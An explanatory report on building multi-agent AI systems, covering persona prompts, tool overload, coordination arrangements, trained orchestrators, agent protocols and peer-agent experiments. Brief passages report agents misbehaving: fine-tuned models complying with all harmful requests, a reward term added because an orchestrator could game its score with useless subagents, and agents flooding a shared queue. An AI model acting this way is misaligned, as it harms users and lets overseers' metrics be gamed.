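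In one example, a model was asked for a way to predict sepsis in patients with brain injuries. Without a role, it described a generic data-science method. With "as a data scientist" added to the prompt, it warned that the usual fluid treatment can be dangerous for these patients. But roles also led to longer answers with more unsupported detail. Of the 321 such failures the researchers sorted from one model, about a third were statistics and a quarter were names of people or institutions.

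Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026), in *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, found a similar trade-off in six models, including Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. Accuracy on a multiple-choice knowledge test fell from 71.6% to 68.0% with a short expert persona and to 66.3% with a long one. Coding scores also fell, but writing and information extraction improved. A "safety monitor" persona raised the refusal rate on one set of harmful requests from 53.2% to 70.9%.

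Hu and colleagues conclude that personas help with format, which seems to contradict Ji and colleagues, probably because they measured different things. In Hu's test, a model graded the format. An email with a proper subject line and numbered points scores well on that test but can still break a rule about its exact length.

In other tests, personas made little difference to overall quality. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) tested 38 expert roles on 1,140 questions and found only small average effects and no general gain in ability, with the best results in advisory fields such as medicine and psychology. Kassis (2026), in *mimeo*, tested Claude Sonnet 5 on engineering tasks with planted problems. The agent found 94% to 97% of the problems whether it had no persona, a one-line persona, or a long profile of a named expert. The tasks were too easy to reveal a benefit, but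 the results suggest that a current model can do competent work without a persona.

These experiments mostly tested written answers, and agents with tools may respond differently. Even so, calling a reviewer agent "senior" is unlikely to help much, and may hurt, when its report has to fit an exact format. A persona makes more sense for an agent that gives advice, where tone and depth matter more than following instructions exactly.

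### How many tools an agent can handle

Long tool lists fill the context with definitions, and similar tools are easy to confuse. *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) cites a set-up reported by Anthropic in which 58 tools took up about 55,000 tokens, or roughly 950 per tool, before the user had asked for anything. Simple tools can need far fewer, perhaps 200 each, so the number of tools is only a rough guide to how much context they use.

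Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?*, measured how much having many tools to choose from confuses a model. They used a keyword search to rank 370 functions for each of 120 requests, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 then had to choose one function from the top of the ranking. In one version, a small trained program decided how many functions to show for each request.

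| Functions shown | Right one in the list | Chosen when in the list | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 65.0% | 100% | 65.0% |
| 2.2 on average | 76.9% | 93.1% | 71.7% |
| 5 | 84.2% | 87.1% | 73.3% |

The averages in the third column cover different requests for each list length, so they are weak evidence that a few extra tools do real harm. Longer lists contain the right function for more of the hard requests, which lowers their average. For the 78 requests where the search ranked the right function first, every list contained it. Claude chose correctly 96.2% of the time from the shorter lists and 94.9% from lists of five, a difference of about one request. Overall, the lists of five did slightly better.

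On the 23 requests where the search had ranked the right function second to fifth, Claude picked the right one from five functions only 60.9% of the time. The collection includes pairs such as `calc_area_triangle` and `calculate_triangle_area`, which would also confuse a person.

None of these studies found a threshold at 15 to 20 tools, the range given in Anthropic's rule of thumb. Five similar tools were enough to cause errors, and Kim and colleagues found no significant effect of tool count across their six benchmarks. *When Single-Agent with Skills Replace Multi-Agent Systems and When They Fail* (2026) reports a capacity threshold for choosing among skills, but identifies similarity as the main cause of errors. In *Beyond Static Tools* (2026), expanding a library of scientific tools from 100 to 500 did not reliably help, and sometimes lowered accuracy because near-duplicates crowded out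 the right tool.

The evidence fits OpenAI's explanation, that overlap between tools causes the problem, better than it fits a fixed limit on the number of tools. Anthropic itself expects the limit to shift as models improve. A developer with 20 tools therefore has reason to look for overlap. One simple test is to run the same cases twice, once with the full list and once with a short list that always includes the right tool. If accuracy barely changes, the long list uses extra tokens but isn't causing wrong choices.

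### Searching for tools and loading skills

Anthropic gives the example of an agent that works with a customer database, a marketing system and a messaging service, each with 10 to 15 operations, and argues for using three specialists under an orchestrator instead. Each specialist has a short tool list, but the orchestrator can send a request to the wrong specialist. Merging or renaming similar tools avoids that risk, as does tool search.

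With tool search, the agent starts with a search function instead of the full list of tools. When it needs to update a contact, it searches for a tool to do so, and the software adds only the matching definitions to its context. Anthropic reports that this cuts token use by up to 85% and improves the agent's choice of tools. In the 58-tool example, an 85% cut would reduce the definitions from 55,000 tokens to about 8,000.

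But the search can miss the right tool. On one benchmark, Repantis and colleagues found that a keyword search ranked the right tool first for only 33% of requests, while a search that compared meanings did so for 60%. One tool for questions about time dilation was named `reflect_notes`. Clear names and descriptions therefore still matter when the agent has to search.

A developer also has to decide how many results the search should return. Repantis and colleagues compare the success of a search with pure luck. If it shows $K$ of $N$ tools and one is right, a random list would include that tool with probability $K/N$. Their measure, in bits, is

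$$\text{BoR} = \log_2\left(\frac{P_{\text{found}}}{K/N}\right),$$

where $P_{\text{found}}$ is the share of requests for which the list contains the right tool. Each bit means the search is twice as good as chance. With 370 functions, showing five finds the right one 84.2% of the time and scores about 6.0 bits. Showing 50 finds it 90.8% of the time but scores only 2.7 bits, because a random list of 50 would often succeed too. A small program trained to maximize this score found the right function 90.3% of the time while showing seven on average, because it showed more only when the ranking looked uncertain.

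Skills apply the same idea to instructions. In Claude Code, a skill is a folder with a main instruction file and, if needed, templates, examples and scripts. The agent has a short description of each skill and loads the rest when a task matches the description or the user asks for the skill. Anthropic gives no figure for how many tokens this saves. As a hypothetical example, twelve skills of 2,000 tokens each would take 24,000 tokens if the agent loaded them all, but 2,600 if it loaded one skill and a 50-token description of each.

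A skill runs in the agent's existing context, so no handoff is needed, but the search results and files the agent reads stay in that context. A skill therefore suits a procedure that draws on the conversation, such as writing release notes for work just finished. A subagent is better for a job that needs different tools or produces a lot of text nobody will need again.

The main weakness of skills is that an agent may not load them. In a small test by Kassis, an agent opened an installed skill by itself in only 5 of 16 runs. If a reviewer must always follow a procedure, the developer should put it in the system prompt or name the skill in the agent's definition so that it loads at the start. Kassis also notes that results differ across studies, with large gains in one on automatically graded tasks and almost none in others on real software work.

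### When a smaller model is enough

*AutoTool* (2025) supports the main premise of the Nvidia paper's case for small models, that an agent uses only a narrow part of a large model's abilities. Across 6,014 tool calls in a simulated science laboratory, an agent followed `go_to` with `look_around` 88.7% of the time. A step that predictable doesn't need a large model, and perhaps doesn't need a model at all, since ordinary code can make the second call automatically.

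Results for code review are mixed and harder to predict. Yang, He and colleagues found that small OpenAI models such as GPT-5.6 Luna gave the best value among cheap models, while large Anthropic models found the most bugs. In security tests by Yang, Yang and colleagues, seven of the eight models succeeded at least nine times in ten on easy flaws, which nearly all the other agents found. On flaws that few others found, the four best models caught about half, and the other four caught at most one in five. A test made up of easy cases would therefore make a cheap reviewer look nearly as good as an expensive one.

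A smaller model can also cost more. In the same security tests, at autumn 2026 prices, Claude Opus 5.5 found 74.0% of the flaws for $0.44 per review, while the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 found 59.2% for $0.83. Suppose a team reviews 1,000 changes a month, 20 of which contain a security flaw, with the same costs and success rates as in the tests.

| | Opus 5.5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly cost | $440 | $830 |
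| Flaws found, of 20 | About 15 | About 12 |
| Cost per flaw found | About $30 | About $70 |

Sonnet, the smaller model, costs nearly twice as much as Opus and misses three more flaws. A review's cost is the number of tokens times the price per token, so a model with cheaper tokens can still cost more if it reads and reasons more. To match Opus on cost per flaw found, Sonnet would have to do a review for about 35 cents. This comparison covers only one pair of models on one kind of work, and Lin's database project saved a lot by using cheaper workers. Developers should compare models by the cost of a correct result on their own cases, because token prices alone can mislead.

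A developer can also set each subagent's reasoning effort, which involves a similar choice. In the tests by Yang, He and colleagues, raising the effort increased the share of bugs found from 36% to 57%, at 23 times the cost. A more capable model at lower effort may therefore be better value.

Fine-tuning a small model makes most sense when the job is narrow, frequent and easy to grade. The tiny program that chose how many functions to show is an extreme case, since it ran on an ordinary processor and made only one decision. For broader roles, training can remove abilities the developer wanted to keep. Hu and colleagues tested models that had been further trained on a larger model's reasoning, mostly in science, mathematics and programming. These models refused none of the harmful requests in the safety tests, with or without a persona. The researchers attribute this to the lack of refusal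 examples in the training data.

A fine-tuned model can also fall behind quickly. Between February and July 2026, the share of open-source bugs found by the best review agent rose from 47.7% to 71.9% as Anthropic released new models. A team using a general model could get that improvement by changing one line of the agent's definition, but a team with its own fine-tuned model would have to retrain it.

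## Coordinating the agents

Once each agent is defined, the developer has to choose how the system will decide which agent acts next, what text it receives and when the work is over. Ordinary code can make all of these decisions, which makes the system a workflow, or the developer can leave some of them to a model. Anthropic's guide to building agents and its *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describe most of the arrangements in use.

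### Seven arrangements

| Arrangement | What chooses the next step | What each agent works from | How the work ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed chain | Code | The previous step's output | After the last step |
| Routing | A classifier, once | The user's request | The chosen specialist answers |
| Parallel branches | Code | Its own part, or the same question as the others | Code combines the results |
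| Orchestrator with subagents | The orchestrator | Its assignment | The orchestrator judges the answer complete |
| Long-lived team | A coordinator assigns jobs, and each worker chooses its own steps | Its assignment and its own earlier work | Every worker has reported |
| Message bus | Incoming events, which a router delivers | Messages on the topics it follows | When an event leads to no further messages |
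| Shared workspace | Each agent, for itself | Everything in the workspace | A rule set in advance, such as a time limit |

A fixed chain suits work whose steps never change, such as writing an outline, checking it against a list of requirements and then writing the document. But a mistake in the outline carries through to the document, so Anthropic suggests using ordinary code to check the work between steps and stop a faulty outline before the next step uses it.

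Routing suits requests that fall into clear categories. A shop can send refund requests and technical questions to different specialists, or send easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model. The typical failure is misrouting. If the router picks the right specialist 95% of the time, the right specialist answers correctly 90% of the time, and misrouted requests all fail, the system answers 85.5% of requests correctly.

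One variant has no router, and any agent can transfer the conversation to another by calling a tool. OpenAI released Swarm, a teaching framework for this approach. *SemaClaw* (2026) points out its weakness on long jobs. The receiving agent gets a set of shared variables but not the previous agent's reasoning, and if the chain of transfers breaks, there is no common record to restart from.

Parallel branches can divide a task or repeat it. For example, one model can answer a user while another screens the request for inappropriate content, or models given different prompts can all search the same code for security flaws. The typical failure is a stalled branch, because the system can't combine the results until the slowest branch finishes. A time limit solves this, provided the combined answer lists any missing branches.

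An orchestrator suits a task whose parts are fairly independent but vary from one request to the next. Anthropic's two guides differ slightly on when to use one. The older guide recommends an orchestrator when nobody can predict the subtasks. The newer one recommends it over a message bus when the developer knows the sequence of steps in advance, and gives the example of a code review with separate checks for security, tests, style and architecture. If every change gets the same four checks, ordinary code can start them, so an orchestrator is more useful when it can skip or add checks. Orchestrators typically fail by losing information. If the security subagent finds a flaw in the login code that affects the architecture review, the architecture subagent learns of it only if the orchestrator passes it on.

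A long-lived team suits large jobs that split into separate parts, such as moving each service in a big program to a new framework. Workers keep their history between assignments. Anthropic says this familiarity improves their results but gives no measurement, and in the ledger experiment errors rose quickly as the context filled. The typical failure is two workers making conflicting edits to the same file. The coordinator also has trouble telling when the job is done, since one worker may finish in two minutes and another in twenty.

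A message bus is software that passes messages between agents by topic. It suits work that arrives as unpredictable events, such as security alerts. One agent sorts each alert by type and severity, and agents subscribed to that type investigate it. A developer can add an agent for a new kind of threat without changing the others. But if the router drops an alert, no agent investigates it, and there is no crash to reveal the failure.

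In a shared workspace, such as a common folder or database, agents read one another's findings and add their own. This suits research in which one discovery redirects other searches. For example, if an agent reading scientific papers finds an important researcher, an agent reading industry reports can then look up that researcher's company. The typical failure is a loop in which two agents keep responding to each other's notes, using tokens without finding anything new.

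Real systems often mix these arrangements, for example by giving an orchestrator's subagents a shared workspace for one part of the job. Anthropic recommends starting with an orchestrator for most uses and changing the arrangement only where it works poorly. The controlled comparisons described earlier covered only some of the seven arrangements, so they do little to test this advice.

### One research question from start to finish

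The trace below follows the published design of Anthropic's research system. The question is invented, and the token counts and times are illustrative. A user asks the system to compare bottle deposit schemes in Germany, Norway and Lithuania.

| Step | What happens | Tokens added to the lead agent's context | Tokens in other agents | Clock at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan | The lead agent lists what it needs for each country and saves the plan | 3,000 | 0 | 0:30 |
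| Assignments | It writes one assignment per country | 1,200 | 0 | 0:50 |
| Parallel searches | Three subagents search for 2, 3 and 6 minutes | 0 | 135,000 | 6:50 |
| Returned findings | The lead agent compares three short reports and finds that Norway's return rate is by weight, not by number of bottles | 3,000 | 0 | 7:10 |
| Follow-up | A new subagent looks for a comparable Norwegian figure | 800 | 15,000 | 8:40 |
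| Synthesis | The lead agent writes the answer | 2,500 | 0 | 9:40 |
| Citations | A separate agent matches each claim to its source | 0 | 25,000 | 10:40 |

The lead agent's context grows by 10,500 tokens, while the other agents work through 175,000. These figures count each piece of text once, so they exclude the tokens used to resend each agent's history at every turn.

The lead agent chose three subagents because its prompt contains rules for how much effort to spend on a question. According to Anthropic, finding a simple fact calls for one agent making 3 to 10 tool calls, a comparison calls for two to four subagents making 10 to 15 calls each, and complex research calls for more than ten subagents. Early versions of the system sometimes started 50 subagents for a simple question or searched endlessly for sources that did not exist.

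Running the three searches one after another would have taken 11 minutes instead of 6. Anthropic reports that parallel subagents and tool calls cut research time by up to 90% on complex questions. In this example, parallel searching saved only about a third of the total time, because the slowest search took longer than the other two combined.

In the design that Anthropic described in 2025, the lead agent sits idle while its subagents search. It cannot redirect them during a search, and one slow subagent holds up the whole system. In Claude Code, by contrast, subagents now run in the background by default, and the main agent can send them corrections while they work, according to Anthropic's current documentation.

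### Stopping rules, budgets and recovery

A model may not follow the effort rules in its prompt, so developers also set limits in software. Claude Code has these:

| Limit | Setting | What happens at the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Turns for one subagent | The developer can choose a maximum | The software marks the output as partial, and the parent can resume the subagent |
| Layers of subagents | Three below the main conversation by default | The lowest layer does not get the tool for starting subagents |
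| Subagents running at once | 20 by default | The request fails, with an instruction not to retry |
| Total subagents in a session | No limit | – |

Because the total number of subagents isn't limited, a run can become expensive. If every agent starts five others, three layers contain 5 + 25 + 125 = 155 subagents. At 45,000 tokens each, the average for the three searches above, they would use about 7 million tokens. The limit of 20 would block many of them if they started together, but not if they ran in turn. To cap spending, a developer therefore has to count tokens across the whole session and stop the run at a set total. Each layer also adds a round of summarizing, with the losses that He's model describes.

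A shared workspace needs a stopping rule, because no orchestrator decides when the answer is complete. Anthropic suggests a time budget, a rule that ends the work after several rounds without new findings, or an agent whose only job is to decide whether the workspace holds a sufficient answer. Without a stopping rule, the agents may keep working indefinitely or stop at an arbitrary point when one agent's context fills up.

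A result passed between agents also needs to indicate whether the work was finished or cut short. When a server error interrupts a Claude Code subagent that its parent is waiting for, the parent gets any text the subagent has produced, with a note that the task is incomplete. Without the note, the parent could treat a partial list as complete.

Restarting from the beginning after a crash would waste all the tokens already used. Anthropic's Research system saves regular checkpoints and resumes from where the error occurred. Claude Code keeps each subagent's history in a separate file, for 30 days by default, and can resume the subagent after a restart. Anthropic found that when only a tool fails, telling the agent and letting it adapt works surprisingly well.

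A saved history may not match what the agent has done. Suppose a refund goes through and the system crashes before logging it. The resumed agent has no record of the refund and may issue it again. A common protection is to give each request a unique number, so the payment system can reject a repeat.

Updates can cause similar trouble, because a new version may reach an agent halfway through its task. Anthropic keeps the old and new versions running side by side and gradually moves traffic to the new one.

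### Coordination learned in training

In all of these systems, a developer writes the rules of coordination into prompts or code. The research group Epoch AI predicted in *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) that this would not last. Users once added "let's think step by step" to their prompts, until training made the phrase unnecessary. Epoch AI expected training to do the same for instructions about how many subagents to start.

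The best-documented example so far is Kimi K2.5, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in January 2026. A survey from May, *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), found no other industrial system in its sample whose makers had disclosed training an orchestrator by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and the choices that lead to high scores become more likely.

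*Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot's technical report, describes the method. The orchestrator has tools for creating subagents and assigning work to them, and training changes only the orchestrator. The subagents are fixed copies of an earlier version of the model. Moonshot kept them fixed because a wrong final answer does not reveal whether the orchestrator divided the task badly or a subagent searched badly. The reward for each attempt is

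$$r = \lambda_1 r_{\text{parallel}} + \lambda_2 r_{\text{finish}} + r_{\text{perf}}.$$

- $r_{\text{perf}}$ scores the final result.
- $r_{\text{parallel}}$ rewards the orchestrator for starting subagents. It counters "serial collapse", in which the orchestrator falls back on doing everything itself.
- $r_{\text{finish}}$ rewards subtasks that the subagents complete. Without it, the orchestrator could raise its score by starting many subagents with no useful work to do.

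Moonshot gradually reduces the weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ to zero, so by the end of training only the final result counts.

The training also limits the number of critical steps, which measure how long a run takes when subagents work at the same time. If a run has $T$ stages, then

$$\text{CriticalSteps} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(S_{\text{main}}^{(t)} + \max_i S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)}\right),$$

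where $S_{\text{main}}^{(t)}$ is the number of steps the orchestrator takes in stage $t$, and $S_{\text{sub},i}^{(t)}$ is the number that subagent $i$ takes. Suppose the orchestrator takes one step to start three subagents, which then take 12, 14 and 30 steps. The total is 57 steps, but the critical steps are 1 + 30 = 31. If the orchestrator had divided the same work into 19, 19 and 18 steps, the total would still be 57 and the critical steps only 20. An extra subagent helps only if it shortens the longest branch.

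Moonshot AI trained its model on tasks that favored parallel work, such as wide searches and large batches of downloads, but the prompts did not include instructions to divide the work. In a typical use described in the company's *Kimi Introduces Agent Swarm*, the model was asked for the top three creators in each of 100 niche YouTube subjects. It defined the subjects and then created 100 subagents to search them.

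| Test | K2.5 alone | K2.5 with subagents |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (obscure facts) | 60.6 | 78.4 |
| WideSearch (long lists from many sources) | 72.7 | 79.0 |
| Moonshot's own test of large parallel jobs | 41.6 | 58.3 |

On WideSearch, the group also reached a given score 3 to 4.5 times faster.

The gain of 17.8 points on BrowseComp overstates the benefit of the group. When a single K2.5 agent discarded its old history as its context filled, it scored 74.9, only 3.5 points less than the group. Moonshot also limited critical steps rather than total steps, so the group could do much more work overall. These comparisons are with single agents, so they do not show that a trained orchestrator does better than the same model with a well-written prompt.

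The first version of Moonshot's system could run up to 100 subagents and 1,500 steps. Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm* reports that the system now uses the newer Kimi K3 model and can run up to 300 subagents, with more than 4,000 tool calls per task. But K3 alone scored 90.4 on BrowseComp with a million-token context and without clearing its history, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026). Within six months, a single agent had beaten the K2.5 group's score by 12 points. The group may keep its speed advantage for longer.

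Later papers differ in whether they train the subagents too. *PARSER* (2026), a system for long documents, gives each subagent one section to read and trains only the lead agent, because an existing model can read well enough. *From Delegation to Coordination* (2026) trains the lead agent and the subagents with a method called LEAD-RL, which labels each subagent's report by how useful it was and uses the label to decide whether that subagent gets credit for the group's result.

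| What the training changes | BrowseComp accuracy | Critical steps per question |
|---|---|---|
| The lead agent only | 70.39% | 422 |
| Both, with the same credit for everyone | 71.00% | 323 |
| Both, with credit for useful reports (LEAD-RL) | 73.49% | 244 |

The first two methods left the model less accurate than it was before reinforcement learning. Training only the lead agent can therefore reduce accuracy, even though Moonshot reported good results with it. LEAD-RL also produced more helpful reports and fewer harmful ones than giving every agent the same credit.

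Trained coordination changes how a developer can restrict agents. *SwarmBench* (2026) defines an "agent swarm" as a system in which the orchestrator creates subagents during the run and chooses each one's role, model, tools and context. The developer can't review these definitions beforehand, as they could the code reviewer's, so they have to control which tools the orchestrator can hand out. Written instructions also help. Moonshot warns that K3 may make unexpected decisions when a user's intent is unclear, and recommends stating the model's limits explicitly in the system prompt.

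### Connecting agents from different companies

A developer who owns every agent can connect them using any format, but agents from different companies need a common one. Without a standard, ten agents built on different frameworks may need separate connecting code for each of their 45 pairs. Two open standards now meet most of this need. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in late 2024 to connect agents to tools, and Google introduced Agent2Agent (A2A) in 2025 to connect agents to one another.

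| | MCP | A2A |
|---|---|---|
| Published description | Each tool's name, purpose and input format | An "agent card" with the agent's abilities and how to reach it |
| Request | A tool's name and the values for its inputs | A task, as text, files or structured data |
| Reply | The tool's result | Status updates and the finished work |

A shop's support agent might use MCP to look up an order in the shop's database, and A2A to ask a courier company's agent to trace the parcel. The trace could take hours, so the courier's agent can report that it is still working or needs more information. The shop's developer cannot inspect that agent's prompt or tools, and has only the courier's description of what it does.

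The Agentic AI Foundation, which the nonprofit Linux Foundation directs, hosts both protocols. It launched in December 2025, and A2A joined in August 2026 (A2A Protocol, *A New Chapter for A2A*, 2026). By October, it had 305 member organizations (Agentic AI Foundation, 2026).

More than 150 organizations back A2A, and Google, Amazon and Microsoft have built it into their cloud services. Actual use seems much narrower, however. *Agent2Agent Protocol (A2A)* (Rijo, 2026) found that only 5 of 22 AI firms used it. MCP appears to be better established among model developers. Moonshot's K3 announcement includes results from MCP Atlas, a test of tool use through MCP. Six models from four companies scored between 82.6 and 84.7 on it.

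A2A is also still changing. Version 1.0, from March 2026, changed the message format. For example, the status "working" became "TASK_STATE_WORKING", as Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A v1.0* explains. A program written for the old format may not recognize the new status, which is a problem when two companies upgrade at different times.

The cloud data company Eon found larger gaps when it moved three specialist agents out of its assistant's main program and connected them through A2A. An Eon engineer reports in the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* that the protocol does not carry the identity of the person asking, so a specialist that answers questions about salaries can't tell from the A2A message whether the request comes from the head of finance or an intern. The messages also contain too little information about sources for a second person to check an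 answer. Eon would still choose A2A over writing its own connection for each agent.

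## Groups of agents without a manager

In most of the systems described so far, ordinary code or an orchestrator decides which agent does what. Agents can also work as peers, each with its own assignment and none in charge. Some developers set this up on purpose, but it also happens by accident, such as when two programmers run their agents on the same codebase at the same time. Current models work less well with peers than with subagents.

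### A tool or a colleague

An orchestrator can use a subagent much like a search function. It sends a prompt, gets a result and can check it before going on. Anthropic observes that agents work together efficiently this way, but have trouble when they must treat other agents as lasting colleagues with their own goals. A colleague keeps working between messages, so information about its files and plans soon goes out of date. The two agents may also have been given conflicting instructions.

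*Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compared the two approaches on pairs of requests that two programmers might make without consulting each other. The combined program had to satisfy both requests. In some pairs the edits conflict, as when one programmer wants a list sorted without regard to capital letters, the other wants it in descending order, and both agents rewrite the same line. Other pairs only need a shared interface, as when one agent writes a lookup function and the other writes code that uses it. The table gives success rates for Claude Opus 4.8 on 85 pairs, with the cost relative to a single agent.

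| Arrangement | Colliding requests | Shared interface | Cost, colliding requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent with both requests | 62% | 86% | 1.00 |
| Orchestrator with one subagent per request | 58% | 77% | 1.58 |
| Two agents, one after the other | 54% | 77% | 1.18 |
| Two at once, with no information about each other | 16% | 57% | 1.17 |
| Two at once, each told that the other exists | 26% | 60% | 1.14 |
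| Two at once, with inboxes and checkpoints | 32% | 77% | 2.23 |
| Two at once, with messages and both requests | 56% | 83% | 2.74 |

The case for treating agents as tools is strongest where their work collides. The orchestrator did far better than peers that exchanged messages on colliding requests. The best peers matched it on requests that only needed a shared interface, and in six set-ups with other models, peers with messages averaged 66% on these easier requests, compared with 59% for the orchestrator.

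Testing each agent's part separately does not solve the problem. When the researchers gave each agent tests for its own request, pairs working at the same time still succeeded on only 38% of colliding requests, while a single agent with both sets of tests succeeded on 98%.

An earlier study, *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), gave pairs of peer agents 652 programming tasks. Pairs running on GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half the rate of one agent doing both parts. Messages between the agents reduced clashing edits but did not raise the success rate. The agents mostly used them to settle who would edit which lines. In one case, two agents divided the lines correctly but failed because they never discussed the parameter values their code should use.

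The researchers also read 50 failed runs to find the causes. In 42% of them, one agent had clearly described its work, but the other acted as if that work did not exist. Another 32% involved broken promises, and the remaining 26% involved poor communication, such as an unanswered question. Each agent worked on its own copy of the code, so it could not check the other agent's claim to have added a function. Khatua and colleagues suggest that agents paste the exact function signature into their messages so that the other agent has something definite to build on.

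Larger groups did worse. On 46 of the tasks, success fell from 68.6% with two agents to 46.5% with three and 30.0% with four. Some decline is unavoidable if each extra agent adds another feature that has to work. If each feature succeeded independently at the rate implied by the two-agent result, groups of three and four would succeed 57% and 47% of the time. The rest of the drop probably comes from coordination problems.

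### A bug search with a shared forum

Peers do much better when they do not depend on one another's work. In August 2026, Anthropic gave 45 agents the same prompt asking them to find security flaws in 15 open-source projects. Each agent had its own virtual machine and could post on a shared forum and review the others' findings. A separate arbiter agent decided which reports were new and valid. For comparison, Anthropic also ran agents that each searched a separate section of code and had no contact with one another.

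Using Claude Mythos Preview, the group found 266 flaws and generated 27 million tokens. The separate agents found 21 flaws with 6.5 million. That is about 10 flaws per million tokens for the group and 3 for the separate agents, but the two had different search areas. The separate agents had to look in each project's core directories, while the group could look anywhere, and about half of its flaws were outside the core. When only core code counts, Anthropic finds the two methods comparable in tokens per flaw. (Half of 266 would still be about 5 per million, but with only 21 flaws on the other side, a difference of that size could be luck.)

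So most of the group's advantage seems to have come from choosing where to look. A fairer test of the forum would let separate agents make that choice too.

The separate agents found 21 flaws, and the group found 12 of them. Anthropic calls the two searches complementary because they had only those 12 in common, but that is more than half of what the separate agents found. The group missed the other 9 despite using four times as many tokens, so a team that needs thorough coverage has reason to run both searches. The choice of model also mattered a great deal, since a group running on Claude Opus 4.8 found only 41 flaws.

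Agents in the group built their own tools and came to specialize in particular kinds of flaws. Anthropic predicts that such groups will eventually outperform uncoordinated searching, though the results in core code do not yet show this.

### A game that nobody could play

In the game-building experiment described earlier, agents had to build on one another's code. Anthropic ran groups of 10 to 80 agents for 12 hours, using five Claude models. The agents had a forum and a shared code repository, where they proposed changes for the others to merge into the main version. Whether or not the agents had assigned roles or a chief executive, their games ran too fast for a person to play and had confusing interfaces.

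The groups differed mainly in how many of their proposed changes they merged. With 80 agents, the Sonnet 4.6 group proposed 876 changes and the Opus 4.6 group 980, but both left most of them unmerged. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. For these two models, the merged share fell steeply as the groups grew. Groups running on Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Sonnet 5 merged most of what they proposed.

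Agents can have a high merge rate because they work on separate files, so Anthropic also measured code sharing. For each agent, it calculated the share of each file that other agents had written, then averaged over files, giving more weight to files that the agent had mostly written itself. An agent that wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another would score 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, which indicates that it works mostly on its own files. Of the three models that merged most of their changes, only Sonnet 5 had a relatively high score.

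Working on separate files is not necessarily a fault, and a human manager might well ask for it. But the parts of a game have to fit together, and the number of merged changes does not measure whether they do.

### Compilers, databases and a famous theorem

Some much larger projects have succeeded. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes 16 agents that wrote a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine instructions. The agents had no orchestrator and could not send messages. An agent claimed a task by adding a small text file to the shared repository, and if two agents claimed the same task, the repository software made the second choose another. In two weeks, at a cost of nearly $20,000, they produced a 100,000-line compiler that could compile Linux.

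This worked while there were hundreds of separate failing tests, because each agent could take a different one. But compiling Linux was a single huge task. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' fixes, so 16 agents achieved no more than one would have. Carlini solved this by compiling most of Linux with GCC, an established compiler, and only a random selection of files with the new one. If the result failed, the problem was in those files. Each agent could then look for different bugs in different files.

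The compiler still has serious limits. The code it produces runs more slowly than GCC's, even with all of GCC's optimizations turned off, and it relies on GCC for one part of starting Linux. Toward the end of the project, new features often broke existing ones.

The database project at Cursor had planners, so it was not a group of equals, but its first version shows how quickly uncoordinated edits pile up. In Lin's account, the old system made 68,000 commits (saved changes) in two hours, about 70 times the new system's pace, but much of this work was wasted. In the old system, 1,173 agents edited a single file, which accumulated 7,771 conflicts, compared with 47 for the most contested file in the new system.

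Large groups of agents have also worked on mathematics. In September 2026, dozens of agents completed a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The theorem states that no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n + b^n = c^n$ when $n$ is a whole number greater than 2. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes a second run in November with 1,000 agents.

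| | September | November |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens, with direction from a researcher | 1 lead and 999 helpers |
| Coordination | Prove2Me, a platform built for such proofs | A general-purpose database and shared repository |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Output tokens | About 6 billion | About 2 billion |
| Lines of proof | 13 million | About 1.9 million |

The November agents used the database to claim tasks, share notes and log finished work. They also started with a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 smaller results from the September proof, and they ran on a newer model. The savings therefore cannot be attributed to the larger group.

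Early attempts at the September proof failed because agents lost track of the project's state. Prove2Me solved this with a shared tree that linked each statement to the smaller ones it depended on. According to DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University group, the finished proof has 29,500 intermediate theorems. Proving each one is close to a tool call, in which the input is an exact statement and the output is a proof that a computer can check. The fantasy game had no such pieces, and no program could test whether it was fun.

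### Copies that make the same choice

Copies of one model in similar situations tend to act alike, even when they have many options. Anthropic saw this repeatedly. In an early run of the game experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their first branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". When another group was asked to build something impressive, more than half chose either a compiler or a program that simulates light rays. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures.

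Shared habits do more damage when agents compete for a limited resource. In one experiment, agents had to get jobs through a queue with limited capacity. With no way to coordinate, they wrote programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted only 117 of 2.4 million requests. Requesting more often might help a single agent, but not when all the others do it too.

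Anthropic suggests a forum where agents can agree on rules, though it warns that this depends on the model and on the agents' instructions. An older remedy, used in computer networks, is to make each sender wait a random time before trying again. A developer can build this delay into the queue, so it works whether or not the agents cooperate.

*1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) reports on a study by independent researchers in which 1,000 agents chose between two meaningless options. The agents came to agree even though nobody had rewarded them for it or asked them to. Such agreement is harmless when agents are settling on a naming convention, but dangerous when they are supposed to give independent opinions.

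### Sellers that stop competing

Similar behavior can also weaken competition. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell goods with the same wholesale price and told each to maximize its own profit. Suppose three sellers pay 10 per item and charge 14, and 300 customers buy from whoever is cheapest. Each seller gets 100 customers and earns 400. A seller that cuts its price to 13.99 gets all 300 and earns 1,197. The others then have the same reason to cut their prices, so in theory the price falls close to 10.

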